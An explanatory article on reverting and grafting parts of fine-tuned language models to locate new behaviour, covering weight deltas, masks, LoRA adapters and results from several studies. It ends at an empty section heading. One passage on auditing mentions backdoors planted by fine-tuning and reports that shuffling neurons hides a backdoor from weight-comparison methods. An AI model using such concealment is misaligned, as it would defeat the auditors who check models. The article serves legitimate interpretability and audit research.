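# Reverting parts of a fine-tuned model to find where its new behaviour comes from

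## How parts of a fine-tuned model are reverted and the effect measured

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A developer might take a general language model, show it several thousand medical questions with good answers, and let the training algorithm adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) until its outputs resemble the examples. This produces a second version of the network with the same structure but different weights. The version from just before the fine-tuning under study is called the base model, even if it has already gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a reversion experiment, a researcher resets chosen weights in the fine-tuned model to their base model values and measures how much of the new behaviour remains.

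Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). One reason to run such experiments is that knowing which weights a new behaviour depends on makes it easier to understand.

Reverting parts of a model can also reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, on a set of factual questions and found that it became worse at admitting ignorance. They restored selected neurons to their values from before fine-tuning, then adjusted those neurons slightly to fit the rest of the tuned network. On questions about things that do not exist, the model's F1 score for recognising an unanswerable question (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) rose from 35.46 to 71.90. Accuracy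 on the factual questions fell only slightly, from 30.65 to 30.30. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a similar repair, which resets the neurons that contribute most to over-confident predictions.

Auditors hold a finished model and do not know what its makers, or a saboteur, taught it. Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that the base model is often public, so the auditor can at least look for what changed. Audits can be slow. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites contests in which teams searched for 52 hidden biases and some failed even after tens of hours of work. Comparing the two models identifies weights that may cause the behaviour, and reverting those weights tests whether the behaviour depends on them.

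### The parts a researcher can put back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two blocks, attention first and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Lightly simplified from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, a layer turns the stream z into z″ like this:

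z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

The attention block consists of several heads, which move information from one token position to another. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, its value matrix determines what it takes from them, and its output matrix determines what it writes into the stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, so a single head is a natural unit to revert. In many models, however, several heads share one set of keys and values, and restoring those would change the whole group. Sun and colleagues therefore swap only a head's query and output weights. A head reverted this way still matches its queries against fine-tuned keys and copies fine-tuned values, which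 may be why reverting it has little effect in some cases.

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP block. In the gated MLPs of modern language models it has three strips of weights: a column g of the gate matrix, a column u of the up matrix and a row d of the down matrix. For a normalised input x the neuron computes a single number,

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a × d to the residual stream. (SiLU is a smooth switch, close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.) The gate and up columns set how strongly the neuron fires, and the down row sets the direction in which it writes. Sun and colleagues move all three strips together, since a neuron with one strip from each model would be a unit that neither model ever contained.

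### The delta and the mixed model

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, entry by entry, gives the fine-tuning delta. To keep some of the delta and discard the rest, a researcher multiplies it by a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for every weight:

mixed weights = base weights + mask × delta

*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula with masks found by optimisation. Other researchers choose the mask by hand to match a head, a neuron or a layer. A mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the base model. Reversion sets the mask to zero on the component under test and to one everywhere else. Retention, also known as grafting, does the opposite, so only the component keeps its fine-tuned weights.

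The subtraction assumes that neuron 500 of a layer is the same unit in both models. Ordinary fine-tuning preserves the order of neurons, but they can be shuffled within a layer without changing what the model computes, as long as each neuron's three strips of weights move together. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that such a shuffle hides a backdoor from methods that compare weights. It would also make neuron-by-neuron reversion fail, because the base weights copied into position 500 would belong to a different neuron.

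### Running the experiment

The researcher first picks the unit to revert, based partly on how much computing time the test will take. Sun and colleagues, who insert fine-tuned components one at a time into the base model, needed about 25 hours on three graphics cards to test the neurons of a three-billion-parameter model exactly, and about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model. A shortcut that takes seconds multiplies each weight's delta by its gradient (the rate at which the score changes as that weight moves) and adds up the products for each component. The shortcut's top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact test's by 80% on the smaller model and 49% on the larger one, so it is good enough to draw up a list of candidates but not to replace the exact test.

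Fine-tuning may also change a network's biases, which are constants added after a multiplication, and the gains of its Norm steps, so experimenters must decide whether to revert these along with a component. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) set out their rules in full in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, which studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They keep the attention output bias at its tuned value both when they revert the value and output matrices and when they retain them, so the two operations are not exact opposites. The biases made little difference here. On one task, accuracy was 0.8218 with the attention biases kept and 0.8192 with all biases at base values. Keeping only the changes to the normalisation weights recovered none of the improvement. The division between a normalisation weight and the next matrix is partly a convention, though, because one can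 fold the gain into that matrix without changing what the network computes.

Once the mask and the conventions are fixed, the researcher builds the mixed model by copying parameter values, with no further training. The researcher then runs the mixed model, the base model and the fully tuned model on the same inputs and scores all three the same way. This is easy for a classifier but harder for a model that writes text, because once two models choose different words, they are continuing different texts. One remedy is to feed every model the same written response and compare their predictions word by word, as *When RL Fails after SFT* does with a base and a tuned model.

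Two numbers come out of the comparison:

removal cost = score(tuned) − score(reverted)

recovery = [score(retained) − score(base)] / [score(tuned) − score(base)]

Removal cost measures necessity, or how much worse the tuned model does without the component's changes. Recovery measures sufficiency, or how much of the improvement those changes bring back when the rest of the network keeps its base weights.

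Liao and colleagues trained CLIP to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 0.1359 to 0.9846. With the value and output matrices reverted, accuracy stayed at 0.9846. With only those matrices retained, it was 0.8218, so recovery was (0.8218 − 0.1359) / (0.9846 − 0.1359), or 0.808. Their results for three groups of weights on this task:

| Component | Removal cost (accuracy) | Recovery |
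|---|---|---|
| Value and output matrices | 0.000 | 0.808 |
| Query and key matrices | 0.012 | 0.337 |
| MLP matrices | 0.014 | 0.989 |

The recoveries add up to more than two, and the performance drops add up to less than 0.03. The values in either column can't be read as each part's share of the improvement, because different sets of changes can produce the same correct answers.

Recovery is unstable when fine-tuning changed little, because it divides by the total improvement. Liao and colleagues therefore required a gain of at least 0.20 on their standard datasets and did not use one on which the base model already did too well. The result also depends on which score is used. Reverting the value and output matrices did not reduce accuracy on the charts, but it lowered the average margin between the correct class and its nearest rival from 7.576 to 6.057. When the behaviour under study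 is unwanted, the natural score is how often it occurs, and a high removal cost then means that reverting the part makes the behaviour much less frequent, which is the desired result.

A recovery figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In a matched random control, the researcher applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen weights, distributed across the layers in the same way. On the charts, random subsets regained 0.555 of the improvement in loss (a finer-grained measure of error than accuracy), while the value and output weights regained 0.745.

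### Low-rank adapters, with a worked example

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which makes the delta as large as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a lighter method, low-rank adaptation, that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition beside them. For a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + s × B × A

Here B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The rank r is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A, and s is a fixed scale equal to a chosen constant α divided by r. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, using a rank of 4 on two kinds of attention matrix shrank the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *AILoRA* (2025) also gives this formula, as the standard form of the method.

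LoRA makes reversion easy because it stores the delta of each adapted matrix as a separate term, s × B × A. Leaving that term out restores the base matrix exactly, and if a developer has already merged it into the weights, subtracting it does the same. However, reversion only has an effect on matrices that were given adapters. Hu and colleagues put adapters on attention matrices only and froze the MLPs, so every MLP neuron in a model trained that way has a delta of zero. Reverting those neurons does nothing, even though full fine-tuning might have changed them.

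For example, let W₀ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Let B be the column (1, 0), A the row (0.5, 0.5), the scale 2, and the input (1, 2).

The base output is (1, 2). In the adapter, A reduces the input to a single number, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. B turns that number into the vector (1.5, 0), and the scale doubles it to (3, 0). Adding this to the base output gives the tuned output, (4, 2). Removing the adapter returns the output to (1, 2).

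Resetting B to its starting value removes the update, but resetting A does not. Hu and colleagues start training with B at zero and A at random values, so that the product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base. Suppose A began as (0.5, −0.5). With the trained B still in place, the adapter now computes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, then (−0.5, 0), then (−1, 0), and the output is (0, 2). Neither the base nor the tuned model gives that answer to this input. The starting values of A had no effect on the base model, because a zero B cancelled them, so they don't show what the base model did. W has to return to its old value. The two factors have no fixed meaning of their own, since doubling B and halving A leaves the product the same.

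### Zeroing, reverting and pasting activations

Papers use words such as "ablate", "remove" and "patch" for operations that give different results. To see the differences in the toy case, suppose fine-tuning also changed an earlier layer, so that the matrix now receives (2, 2) instead of the (1, 2) it received in the base model. With the adapter merged in, the tuned matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

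| What the researcher does | What produces the output | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the matrix tuned | Tuned matrix on (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Sets its weights to zero | Zero matrix on (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Reverts its weights to base values | Identity matrix on (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Pastes in the base model's activation | Copy from the base run, on (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Setting a component's weights to zero removes what it learned before fine-tuning as well as what fine-tuning changed, and the earlier learning is usually much the larger part. In the chart experiment of Liao and colleagues, fine-tuning changed a head's combined value and output weights by about 1% of their original size, so zeroing them would have removed roughly a hundred times as much as fine-tuning put in. When Panigrahi and colleagues kept as many as 90% of a tuned model's weights and set the rest to zero, the model could no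 longer do its task without retraining. This failure did not occur when the discarded weights took their base values instead. Zeroing an adapter, however, does revert the full matrix to its base values, because the adapter is itself the difference between the tuned and base weights. Experiments that "ablate" adapters are therefore reversions.

Activation patching leaves the weights unchanged and replaces a component's activation, meaning its output during a particular run, with its output from another run. In the usual version, as Sun and colleagues describe it, both runs use the same model on different inputs. In the version that serves as an alternative to weight reversion, the researcher runs the tuned model and, at a chosen component, substitutes the output the base model computed on the same input. In the toy case this gives (1, 2), because the substituted vector also reflects the base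 model's earlier layer. Reverting the weights gives (2, 2), because the old matrix acts on the new input. The main objection to patching in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) is that it overwrites whatever information had reached that point, so it cannot show whether a component extracts something new or only passes along what earlier components found. This matters for distinguishing the components where fine-tuning introduced a behaviour from those where the behaviour only becomes visible.

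Changing weights also differs from pasting activations in which token positions it affects. A researcher can paste an activation at a single position, but changed weights normally act at every position. Nief and colleagues get around this by letting the mask vary from token to token. For instance, they can use fine-tuned weights only while the model processes an actor's name and base weights for the rest of the sentence, then check whether the model still names the co-star it learned about in fine-tuning.

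## The case that a small set of weights carries the change

A weight can change during fine-tuning without affecting what the model does. The localised view holds that a small part of the fine-tuning delta produces nearly all of the new behaviour, and that removing the rest would have little effect. Researchers have reset large parts of trained networks to earlier values with little drop in performance, and they have kept only tiny parts of a delta while preserving nearly the full score. If the view is right, someone investigating a new behaviour may need to study only a few layers, or even a few thousand weights.

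### Rolling back whole layers

In one of the early experiments, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019, *Are All Layers Created Equal?*) trained image classifiers from scratch rather than fine-tuning them, then reset one layer at a time to its saved starting weights without retraining. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined the predictions, while resetting any later layer did little harm. When they filled a layer with fresh random numbers instead of its saved values, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they chose. They called the layers that survive a reset to their starting weights "ambient" and the others "critical".

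Much deeper networks also tolerated resets. In a 152-layer image network, resetting a single block raised the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%. A 50-layer network on the harder ImageNet photographs tolerated resets less well, and its error rose from 34.74% to 38.54%.

Two of their other findings matter for later work on fine-tuned models. In the digit network, how far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether the layer could be reset. Also, layers that could be reset one at a time without much damage generally could not be reset together. In a digit network with five hidden layers, resetting everything above the first layer at once did serious damage, though resetting alternate layers worked fairly well. Small losses measured by removing parts separately therefore can't be added up to show that most of a network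 is dispensable.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, moved the experiment to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT-large, a text model with 24 layers, on four classification tasks. They then returned eight layers at a time to their pre-trained values and kept the small output layer that fine-tuning had added for the task. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

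| Task | Fully tuned | Layers 0–7 reverted | Layers 8–15 reverted | Layers 16–23 reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 86.54 | 86.73 | 84.71 | 32.85 |
| RTE (a smaller task of the same type) | 75.45 | 73.29 | 70.04 | 47.29 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.04 | 93.69 | 93.12 | 59.29 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.20 | 87.99 | 80.15 | 78.17 |

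Reverting the bottom third of the model never lowered a score by more than 2.21 points, and it slightly improved the score on MNLI. Reverting the top third reduced MNLI accuracy to about chance for a task with three possible answers. The MRPC result is less clear-cut, because reverting the middle third lowered the score almost as much as reverting the top third. The large drops are harder to interpret than the small ones, because the output layer was trained on vectors from the tuned top layers and now received a different sort. Still, the changes to the bottom third were nearly unnecessary on every task, at least when the changes to the other two thirds were kept.

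### Searching for a tiny graft that works

Eight layers of BERT-large are still a large set of weights. Panigrahi and colleagues wanted to know how few fine-tuned weights would be enough if they were chosen individually. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks. For each task, they looked for a sparse mask (one with very few 1s) that would preserve the task score.

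There are far too many masks to try one by one, so they let the entries take values between zero and one and used gradient descent:

mask = start × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − start) × σ(S)

Here "start" is a first guess made of zeros and ones, S holds one adjustable number per weight, and σ maps that number to a value between zero and one. The search begins with every σ(S) near zero, so the mask is almost identical to the first guess. Raising σ(S) for a weight moves its mask entry away from the first guess, from zero toward one or from one toward zero. For example, a weight outside the first guess with σ(S) at 0.9 receives 90% of its delta. Gradient descent adjusts S so that the mixed model makes fewer errors on the task, while the base and tuned weights stay fixed. The search ran for only 100 steps, which kept the mask close to the first guess and therefore small.

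Panigrahi and colleagues took the 0.001% of weights that had moved furthest during fine-tuning as their first guess. This is a sensible place to start, since a weight that hasn't moved cannot contribute to the change, and many of these weights were still in the final mask. But when the masks were very small, the most-moved weights alone did much worse than a learned mask of the same size. A likely reason is that the effect of a change depends on both how far the weight moved and how sensitive the output is to that weight, and ranking by movement ignores the sensitivity.

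The final masks covered at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models scored at least 95% as high as the fully tuned ones on every task tested at that size. With 64 examples per class, they fell below 95% on three of the 13 tasks, scoring about 93% or 94% as high.

These percentages flatter the method somewhat, because they are shares of the final score and not of the improvement. On a task with two possible answers, guessing already earns about half the score. Random grafts of the same size provide a rough floor, since changing so few weights at random should barely alter the base model. Measured from that floor, the grafts recovered between 88% and all of the gain on the four tasks for which Panigrahi and colleagues report random grafts:

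| Task | Random graft | Learned graft | Fully tuned | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 1.01 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 65.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 0.94 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 0.91 |
| QQP (are two questions the same?; F1 score) | 51.6 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 0.88 |

This is still a remarkable result for one weight in ten thousand. The choice of weights clearly matters at this scale, because on QNLI even random grafts a hundred times larger stayed at 50.7. In other models, though, sizeable random subsets do recover much of the gain. The graft reproduces the tuned model's score better than its individual answers. On QNLI, the grafted and tuned models chose the same label for 88.9% of the test items.

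The result also held beyond the original setting, with somewhat larger masks. The mask had to cover 0.05% of the weights in GPT-2 small, which generates text, and 0.03% in RoBERTa models trained on up to 50,000 examples per class.

### What the rest of the delta does

If so few weights are enough for the task, the other changes might be useless or harmful. Panigrahi and colleagues found some evidence that these changes harm calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. When the researchers kept only the graft, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 points to 3.1 on SST-2 and from 10.2 to 1.0 on QNLI.

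Grafted models also did better than fully tuned models on related tasks that neither had trained on. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, a model fully tuned on QNLI scored 62.1 and its graft scored 80.1. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the graft captures a core skill, while the remaining changes partly fit quirks of the training set.

The small number of changed weights cannot be the whole reason that grafted models are less overconfident. The researchers also trained low-rank adapters containing about 0.05% as many weights as the model, and these had an average calibration error of 7.3 points, against 2.7 for grafts of the same size. The comparison isn't clean, though, because they trained the adapters with a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates), and the choice of optimiser matters a great deal.

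A small graft would also help explain why fine-tuning works with so little data. With 4,096 examples per class, the tuned QNLI model got every training example right but only 88% of the test examples. When Panigrahi and colleagues retrained only the weights in the graft, starting from the base model, the gap between training and test performance was about one point. They prove that, for a model that adjusts only s chosen weights, this gap is with high probability at most

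2 × √[(s log q + log Θ + log(1/δ)) / n]

where q is the number of values each weight can take, Θ the number of different masks the search might return, δ the allowed chance of failure and n the number of training examples. Fewer adjustable weights mean a smaller possible gap. The formula only indicates a trend here, however. With 5,000 weights stored as 32-bit numbers and 8,192 examples, the right-hand side is above 7, while the error it is supposed to limit cannot exceed 1.

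### Separate regions for separate tasks

A stronger version of the localised view is that different skills occupy different weights. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once, then searching it for a separate mask for each task, this time starting from an empty mask. The masks overlapped very little, though similar tasks, such as two sentiment datasets, shared somewhat more weights than unrelated ones.

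Keeping the mask for one task generally improved that task and a few close relatives, but not the others. When the researchers combined the masks for a group of tasks, the grafted model kept around 70% of the gains on that group. They had not trained the masks to work together, so this is good evidence that the masks pick out something specific to each task. Transfer sometimes went only one way. The mask for MRPC helped with QQP, which also asks whether two texts mean the same thing, but the QQP mask did not help with MRPC.

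How much the masks overlap depends partly on where the search starts. When the researchers started every task's search from the same set of most-moved weights, the final masks overlapped more. The tasks still affected one another in a similar pattern, though less sharply. "Nearly disjoint" therefore describes the masks found by starting from an empty mask, and other masks might overlap more and work equally well.

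The separation can help a model retain earlier tasks as it learns new ones. After training in sequence on QNLI, AG News and SST-2, an ordinary model's QNLI score had dropped from 88.0 to 67.5. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained only the weights in each new task's mask and left earlier tasks' weights alone, the QNLI score was 86.5. However, the user must assemble a different mixed model for each task.

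### The choice of optimiser

Panigrahi and colleagues obtained these sparse grafts from models they had trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When they repeated the search on single-task models trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, the resulting sparse grafts performed much worse on both SST-2 and QNLI.

AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights that hardly affect the task can therefore move about as far as weights that affect it strongly, which probably explains why the useful change is spread over more weights.

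Sparse grafts reappeared when the researchers added an l1 penalty to fine-tuning, a charge proportional to the total distance that all the weights have moved:

training loss = task loss + 0.001 × sum of |tuned weight − base weight|

Under this rule, training favours moving a weight further only while each additional unit of movement lowers the task loss by more than 0.001. This discourages small, marginally useful changes and concentrates the training on fewer weights.

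The AdamW result supports the localised view in one respect, because it shows that the mask search evidently needs the right sort of delta to succeed. The search uses the task's correct answers and has many possible masks to choose from, so it might have been able to build a working model from almost any delta without finding where fine-tuning put the skill. But it failed on the AdamW models, where it had just as many masks to choose from.

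The result also severely limits this view. The model and tasks were the same across training methods, so how concentrated the change is depends on the training method as well as on what the model learns. Finding a sparse graft after training with the penalty is also weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the penalty was there to make the change sparse. An investigator who receives an AdamW-trained model can't assume that a 0.01% graft exists. The one exception was a model trained with AdamW on all eight tasks at once, which had sparse, task-specific grafts without any penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several tasks pushes a model to keep its skills separate.

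*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) also uses an l1 penalty, but applies it to the mask during the search, without changing fine-tuning. This gives finer control over the size of the mask than stopping the search early. When the researchers merged grafts from several tasks into one model, the penalised masks performed about as well as those of Panigrahi and colleagues on language tasks and better on image tasks.

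### Restoring the most-changed weights

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) approached the same idea in a larger language model by removing changes instead of keeping a few. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, they used AdamW to fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, to answer factual questions from memory.

First they sorted the facts by how well the base model already knew them, measured by how many of 210 sampled sentences about each fact it completed correctly. They trained separate models on facts from each of five groups, ranging from facts the base model never got right to facts it got right more than three quarters of the time. Training on more facts often lowered the score. The model trained on 1,920 facts that the base model never got right scored 44.96%, compared with 55.33% for one trained on 240.

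Ye and colleagues then ranked the weights by how much fine-tuning had changed them and restored them to their base values, starting with the most changed. The table gives accuracy for the models trained on 1,920 examples, and its column headings show how often the base model already got the training facts right.

| Weights restored | Share of total relative change undone | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
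|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44.96 | 52.43 | 58.80 | 57.70 | 55.22 |
| 1% | about 71% | 46.73 | 53.72 | 59.85 | 58.68 | 55.88 |
| 5% | about 82% | 49.85 | 55.96 | 61.10 | 59.65 | 57.34 |
| 10% | about 87% | 52.10 | 57.14 | 61.67 | 60.02 | 58.24 |
| 20% | about 92% | 54.81 | 58.33 | 62.21 | 58.93 | 58.66 |
| 40% | about 96% | 55.44 | 22.06 | 59.97 | 6.92 | 56.50 |
| 60% | about 99% | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

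Restoring 20% of the weights improved all five models. Ye and colleagues got the largest gain, 10.48 points, by restoring 40% of the weights in the model trained on never-known facts. That brought its score to 55.44, almost exactly that of the model trained on only 240 such facts, so much of the benefit may come from undoing the damage of excessive training. Restoration did more than that for the model with the best score in the table, 62.21, which is well above the 59.32 of the corresponding 240-example model.

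Models trained on 240 examples gained less from restoring weights, and fewer of their weights could be restored before performance dropped. Four of the five still improved when a fifth of their weights were restored, but the score of the model trained on the best-known facts fell from 53.97 to 46.45. A test on school mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 57.69% to 59.60% with a tenth of the weights restored and fell to zero with 40% restored.

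Ye and colleagues summarise their result by saying that up to 90% of parameter updates are unnecessary. That figure is a share of the total relative change, not of the weights. They reached it by restoring 20% of the weights and leaving the other 80% at their tuned values. When they restored 60%, every model collapsed. The 80% left tuned is not a small set in the way that 8,500 weights are.

The ranking by relative change also matters. The researchers divided each weight's movement by its original size, so weights that started close to zero rank near the top even if they moved very little. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has changed by 200%, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has changed by only 10% but moved fifty times as far. Many of the "most changed" weights may therefore have had little effect to begin with. This would also help reconcile the result with that of Panigrahi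 and colleagues, who ranked weights by absolute movement and found that the top of their list was a useful place to look for important weights.

The experiment establishes that a large share of the change to the weights, by one reasonable measure, contributes nothing to the score. In most cases it did not even help the models fit their training data. When a fifth of the weights were restored to their values before fine-tuning, accuracy on the training questions rose for four of the five models trained on 1,920 examples.

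### Which layers matter

The dispensable changes were spread almost evenly over the model's 32 layers. Ye and colleagues also restored blocks of four layers, one block at a time, and the results differed sharply between blocks. The layer results do not include scores for the unrestored models, but they closely match the models trained on 240 examples, whose scores are in the first row below.

| Layers restored | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
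|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (240 examples) | 55.33 | 57.96 | 59.32 | 59.12 | 53.97 |
| 0–3 | 9.83 | 21.59 | 53.75 | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| 4–7 | 57.05 | 58.22 | 56.50 | 59.43 | 53.72 |
| 8–11 | 55.59 | 57.83 | 59.54 | 59.12 | 54.04 |
| 12–15 | 55.56 | 58.02 | 59.38 | 59.17 | 53.94 |
| 16–19 | 55.22 | 58.03 | 59.26 | 59.15 | 53.74 |
| 20–23 | 55.50 | 57.99 | 59.36 | 59.18 | 53.91 |
| 24–27 | 55.14 | 57.96 | 58.95 | 59.15 | 53.14 |
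| 28–31 | 57.60 | 57.99 | 34.68 | 50.76 | 47.32 |

Restoring any one block between layers 4 and 27 changed accuracy by less than three points. Restoring layers 0 to 3 severely reduced accuracy in four of the five models. The exception was the model trained on facts that the base model got right 25–50% of the time. Restoring its last four layers reduced its accuracy far more than restoring its first four.

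This is the most striking evidence for the localised view in a modern language model. However, Ye and colleagues restored the middle blocks separately, and Zhang and colleagues had already shown that individually dispensable layers may not be dispensable together. The collapse to 2.80 may also partly reflect a mismatch between the restored early layers and the tuned layers that receive their output.

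The experiments also disagree on the location. The top layers mattered most in BERT, the bottom layers usually mattered most in LLaMA-3-8B, and the grafts in RoBERTa were mostly in the middle layers. When Sun and colleagues inserted fine-tuned components into a base model, they found the likely sources of instruction following in shallow layers, which is closer to the LLaMA result than the BERT one. These results don't contradict one another, because the models, tasks and methods differ, but they rule out any general rule about where fine-tuning puts a new behaviour.

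*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) identifies a span of layers related to reasoning in six models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. The researchers copied all the weights in that span from each reasoning-trained model into a matching instruction-tuned model, without further training, and tested the result on mathematics problems. They also copied spans of the same width from elsewhere in the network. The more a copied span overlapped the identified region, the better the resulting model performed. Because the number of copied layers was always the same, this result shows that their location can matter. However, a span of whole layers contains far more than a few thousand weights, so the experiment does not show that a set that small carries the change.

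### From a sufficient set to the only set

The grafting results show that, in some fine-tuned models, a small set of the weight changes can recover much of the new behaviour. They don't show whether other sets would do the same.

In one of Panigrahi and colleagues' own controls, a different set of weights worked nearly as well as the learned mask. They built masks from the weights with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly the base model's predictions respond to small changes in a weight. On SST-2, one such mask, covering 0.01% of the weights, scored 90.8, which is about 90% of the gain over a random graft. Only 9.2% of the weights in either this mask or the learned one were in both, so two largely different sets of a few thousand weights could each produce most of the gain. The same method scored only 65.1 on QNLI, where the learned mask scored 84.7, so not every plausible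 set is enough.

Larger components can also substitute for one another, both on Liao and colleagues' chart task and in their five image-recognition settings. Across those five settings, the changes to the attention value and output matrices alone recovered 43–87% of the accuracy gain, and the changes to the MLP matrices alone recovered 68–99%.

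## What removing adapter contributions has shown about layers and heads

Low-rank adapters make it practical to repeat reversion hundreds of times on a large model. The update s × B × A is separate from the frozen base weights, so a researcher can set B to zero in one layer, run the test, restore B and move on to the next layer without loading a second model.

LoRA can also keep the change small enough to search. The relevant changes in a fully fine-tuned reasoning model are many and diffuse, so Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a minimal adapter and studied that instead in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. Full fine-tuning may implement the same behaviour differently.

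### The pieces of an adapter

Researchers can remove the adapters from a whole layer or from one type of matrix, such as every query matrix in the model. They can also revert a single head. Hu and colleagues adapt the query matrix as a whole, although the model splits its output into one block per head. Zeroing the rows of B that write to a head's block reverts that head's queries without changing the others. For the output matrix, each head supplies a block of the input, so the researcher zeroes the matching columns of A.

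The smallest piece is a rank-one term. Multiplying B by A is the same as pairing each column of B with the matching row of A and adding up the results:

B × A = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Each row a reduces the input to one number, and its column b sets the direction in which the term writes that number. A term looks much like a neuron, so it is tempting to remove the terms one by one and rank them. But when the rank is above one, the terms are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

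B × A = (B × R) × (R⁻¹ × A)

because R and its inverse cancel. The new factors give exactly the same update, but they split it into different terms. As Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, point out, a term's number in the list therefore has no meaning of its own.

For example, take a rank-two adapter with scale 1, where B is the identity matrix and A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Let R have rows (1, k) and (0, 1). The new B is then R itself, and the new A has rows (3, −k) and (0, 1). Their product is the same for every k. Removing the second term is a different matter, as the input (1, 2) shows:

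| k | Output of the whole adapter | Output without the second term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 100 | (3, 2) | (−197, 0) |

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that the choice of R can give a numbered term any size at or above the update's smallest non-zero singular value (1 in the example). In tests on six trained adapters, Kim also found that switching between equivalent factors could change which terms gradient-based scores marked as expendable, even though the adapters' predictions stayed the same.

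Anyone who attributes an effect to one term must therefore state how they split the update. The standard choice is the singular value decomposition (SVD):

B × A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here the u vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the v vectors, and the singular values σ give the sizes of the terms in descending order. In the example, the SVD gives the split with k = 0. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) shows that all factor pairs for the same update lead to the same SVD, except for sign flips, which cancel within a term, and mixing between terms with equal singular values. The calculation also takes little compute. Han and colleagues write B as P × S and the transpose of A as Q × T, where P and Q have perpendicular columns of length one and S and T are r × r, so they need to decompose only the small matrix S × Tᵀ.

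The SVD makes the terms well defined, but it orders them by size, which is a poor guide to their effect. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), which generates adapters for a vision-language model from videos, tests removing one layer's adapter at a time. Removing the large updates in some early layers hardly changed the score, while several later layers mattered more.

This ambiguity doesn't matter when removing a whole layer, matrix or head, because that deletes part of the product B × A, and that product is the same whichever factors the file contains.

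### MLP adapters and attention adapters

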